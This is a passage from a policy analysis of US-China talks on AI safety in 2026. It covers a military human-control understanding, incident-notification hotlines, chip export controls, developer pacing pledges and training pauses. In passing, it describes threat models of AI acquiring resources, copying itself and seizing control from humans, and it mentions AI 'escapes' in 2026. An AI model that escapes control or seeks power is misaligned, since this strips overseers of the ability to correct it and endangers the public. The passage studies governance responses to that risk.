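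If the understanding is real, it is broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Humans were involved in the case of the Chinese cargo ship, but several acted on the false report before one questioned it.

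Trump said that he and Xi both thought safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were a good thing, but that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue due in November took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing it through their existing trade talks. On the 24th, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. No account of a meeting on the 27th or its results appears to have been published by early December. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen was a separate event.

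The wider dispute over technology worsened in those weeks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", hours after Jensen Huang, by then reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips. These controls are likely to affect how officials in Beijing read any American proposal to slow down, even if Washington regards them as separate from the talks.

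### What the two governments say about losing control

Chinese official documents gave more weight to loss of control than the delegation in Geneva seemed to. In September 2024, four months after those talks, a Chinese national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It lists the risk that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidelines and do not limit how capable a model may become.

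In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, he gave more attention to who benefits from AI. He called for open-source AI and help for developing countries, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A bilateral halt would be hard to reconcile with either position unless it offered other countries something.

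The clearest Chinese statement against slowing down comes from Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He told a forum in Hong Kong that fears of losing control were no reason to restrict AI's development, according to the Russian site SIA, which cites the South China Morning Post. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. That exception may be important because these are roughly the systems that worry advocates of a halt. But his rule would face the same difficulty as a treaty that takes effect only after a warning sign.

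At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", said its "bad elements" needed careful management, and promised not to allow any global regulation or "anything to control or stifle" it. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and SIA reports that he also rejected calls by American AI executives to slow down. After the summit, Bessent argued that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

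Both governments thus accept that people should stay in control of AI, but not that this requires slower development. A president can sincerely want human control and still race if he believes that careful engineering at full speed will preserve it. The statements from Shenzhen are weak evidence that either side now believes it must slow down to keep control.

### What developers have offered

Some American developers have gone further than their government. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

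That exchange is close to what Osgood had in mind. Anthropic announced a modest step that did not depend on a bargain, and OpenAI, a competitor, answered it. It worked between two companies in the same country, under the same laws and public pressure. A Chinese laboratory could read the same essay but had less reason to reply. Anthropic also supports tight limits on China's access to chips, so officials in Beijing may see the proposal as an offer to slow down from a company that wants to hold China back anyway. Admitting a Chinese evaluator, or one both governments trusted, would be harder to dismiss.

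Beijing could also see the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatures can show Chinese officials that concern is widespread among American researchers, which may help them believe a later American offer is sincere. But the signatures do not commit any company to stop a particular project, so the letter gave Chinese companies no concrete step to match.

The companies gave up more in the training pauses of 2026. After the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August, OpenAI announced a broader one in late September. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

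A rival state might have found those decisions persuasive, since delaying a flagship product is expensive. But outsiders could not verify what the company had stopped. OpenAI also tied the pause to its own safeguards and not to anything a Chinese developer might do, so Beijing had no offer to respond to. The announcement came in the same week as the Washington summit. If the American government had verified the pause and offered to extend it if a Chinese company did the same, the talks might have had a first reciprocal step to discuss. Trump's opposition to slowing down made such an offer unlikely.

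Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. According to VOA, he found it "hard to imagine" that humans would keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field, and asked researchers to leave the "default path". The warning is more credible because it may hurt his own business. But in September his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and VOA's account of the essay mentions no project that Meta would give up. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, made the first notable reply, calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

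### How much an incident channel can carry

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress on notifying each other of incidents than on any other measure they have discussed. The most obvious use of notification is to keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that either government could currently reassure the other if AI agents got into its sensitive infrastructure.

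How useful a hotline is depends on how quickly each government learns of its own companies' accidents. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing at first thinks it equally likely that this was deliberate or accidental. Beijing expects Washington to report 90% of accidents, and to claim an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks. A notice lowers the probability Beijing assigns to a deliberate attack from 50% to 25%, but silence raises it to about 88%. If Washington hears of only 40% of accidents in time to report them, the correct estimate after silence is about 54%. A hotline could therefore make Beijing more suspicious of an accident than it would have been without one.

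Paul Triolo says in VOA that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to their government, and that the countries would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the countries to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would exclude most of the escapes of 2026, including the one in Australia. A lower threshold would give more warning of a coming loss of control, but the rival would also learn something about a developer's capabilities and weaknesses from each notice.

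Existing channels between Washington and Beijing have been unreliable during disputes. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that regular contact has to exist before a crisis. Regular contact between technical staff might continue even when ministers stop talking, though Beijing suspended some lower-level military contacts in 2022.

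Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits, and the United States does not want to give up its lead. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His colleague Melanie Sisson also expects no breakthrough, but thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

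Cold War history gives Sisson some support. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that might lead to war, and in May 1972 they signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons. They had been negotiating those limits since 1969, so the notification agreement did not cause them. The two governments already wanted limits and settled the easier part first. In 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing was negotiating limits on AI, so McGuire's reading fits the present relationship better.

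His view could still prove wrong if the subjects of the talks change. To run an incident channel properly, the two governments would need mandatory reporting by companies, a shared definition of an escape and some way to check what happened. A treaty that paused development after an agreed warning sign would need the same things. Abiri suggests that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could impose such duties on its own companies. This would require less trust between the governments than a shared limit would, and it would still bring their rules closer together.

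Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Agreeing in writing on what counts as an incident, and naming the officials at each end of the line, would achieve more than another statement that humans should stay in control.
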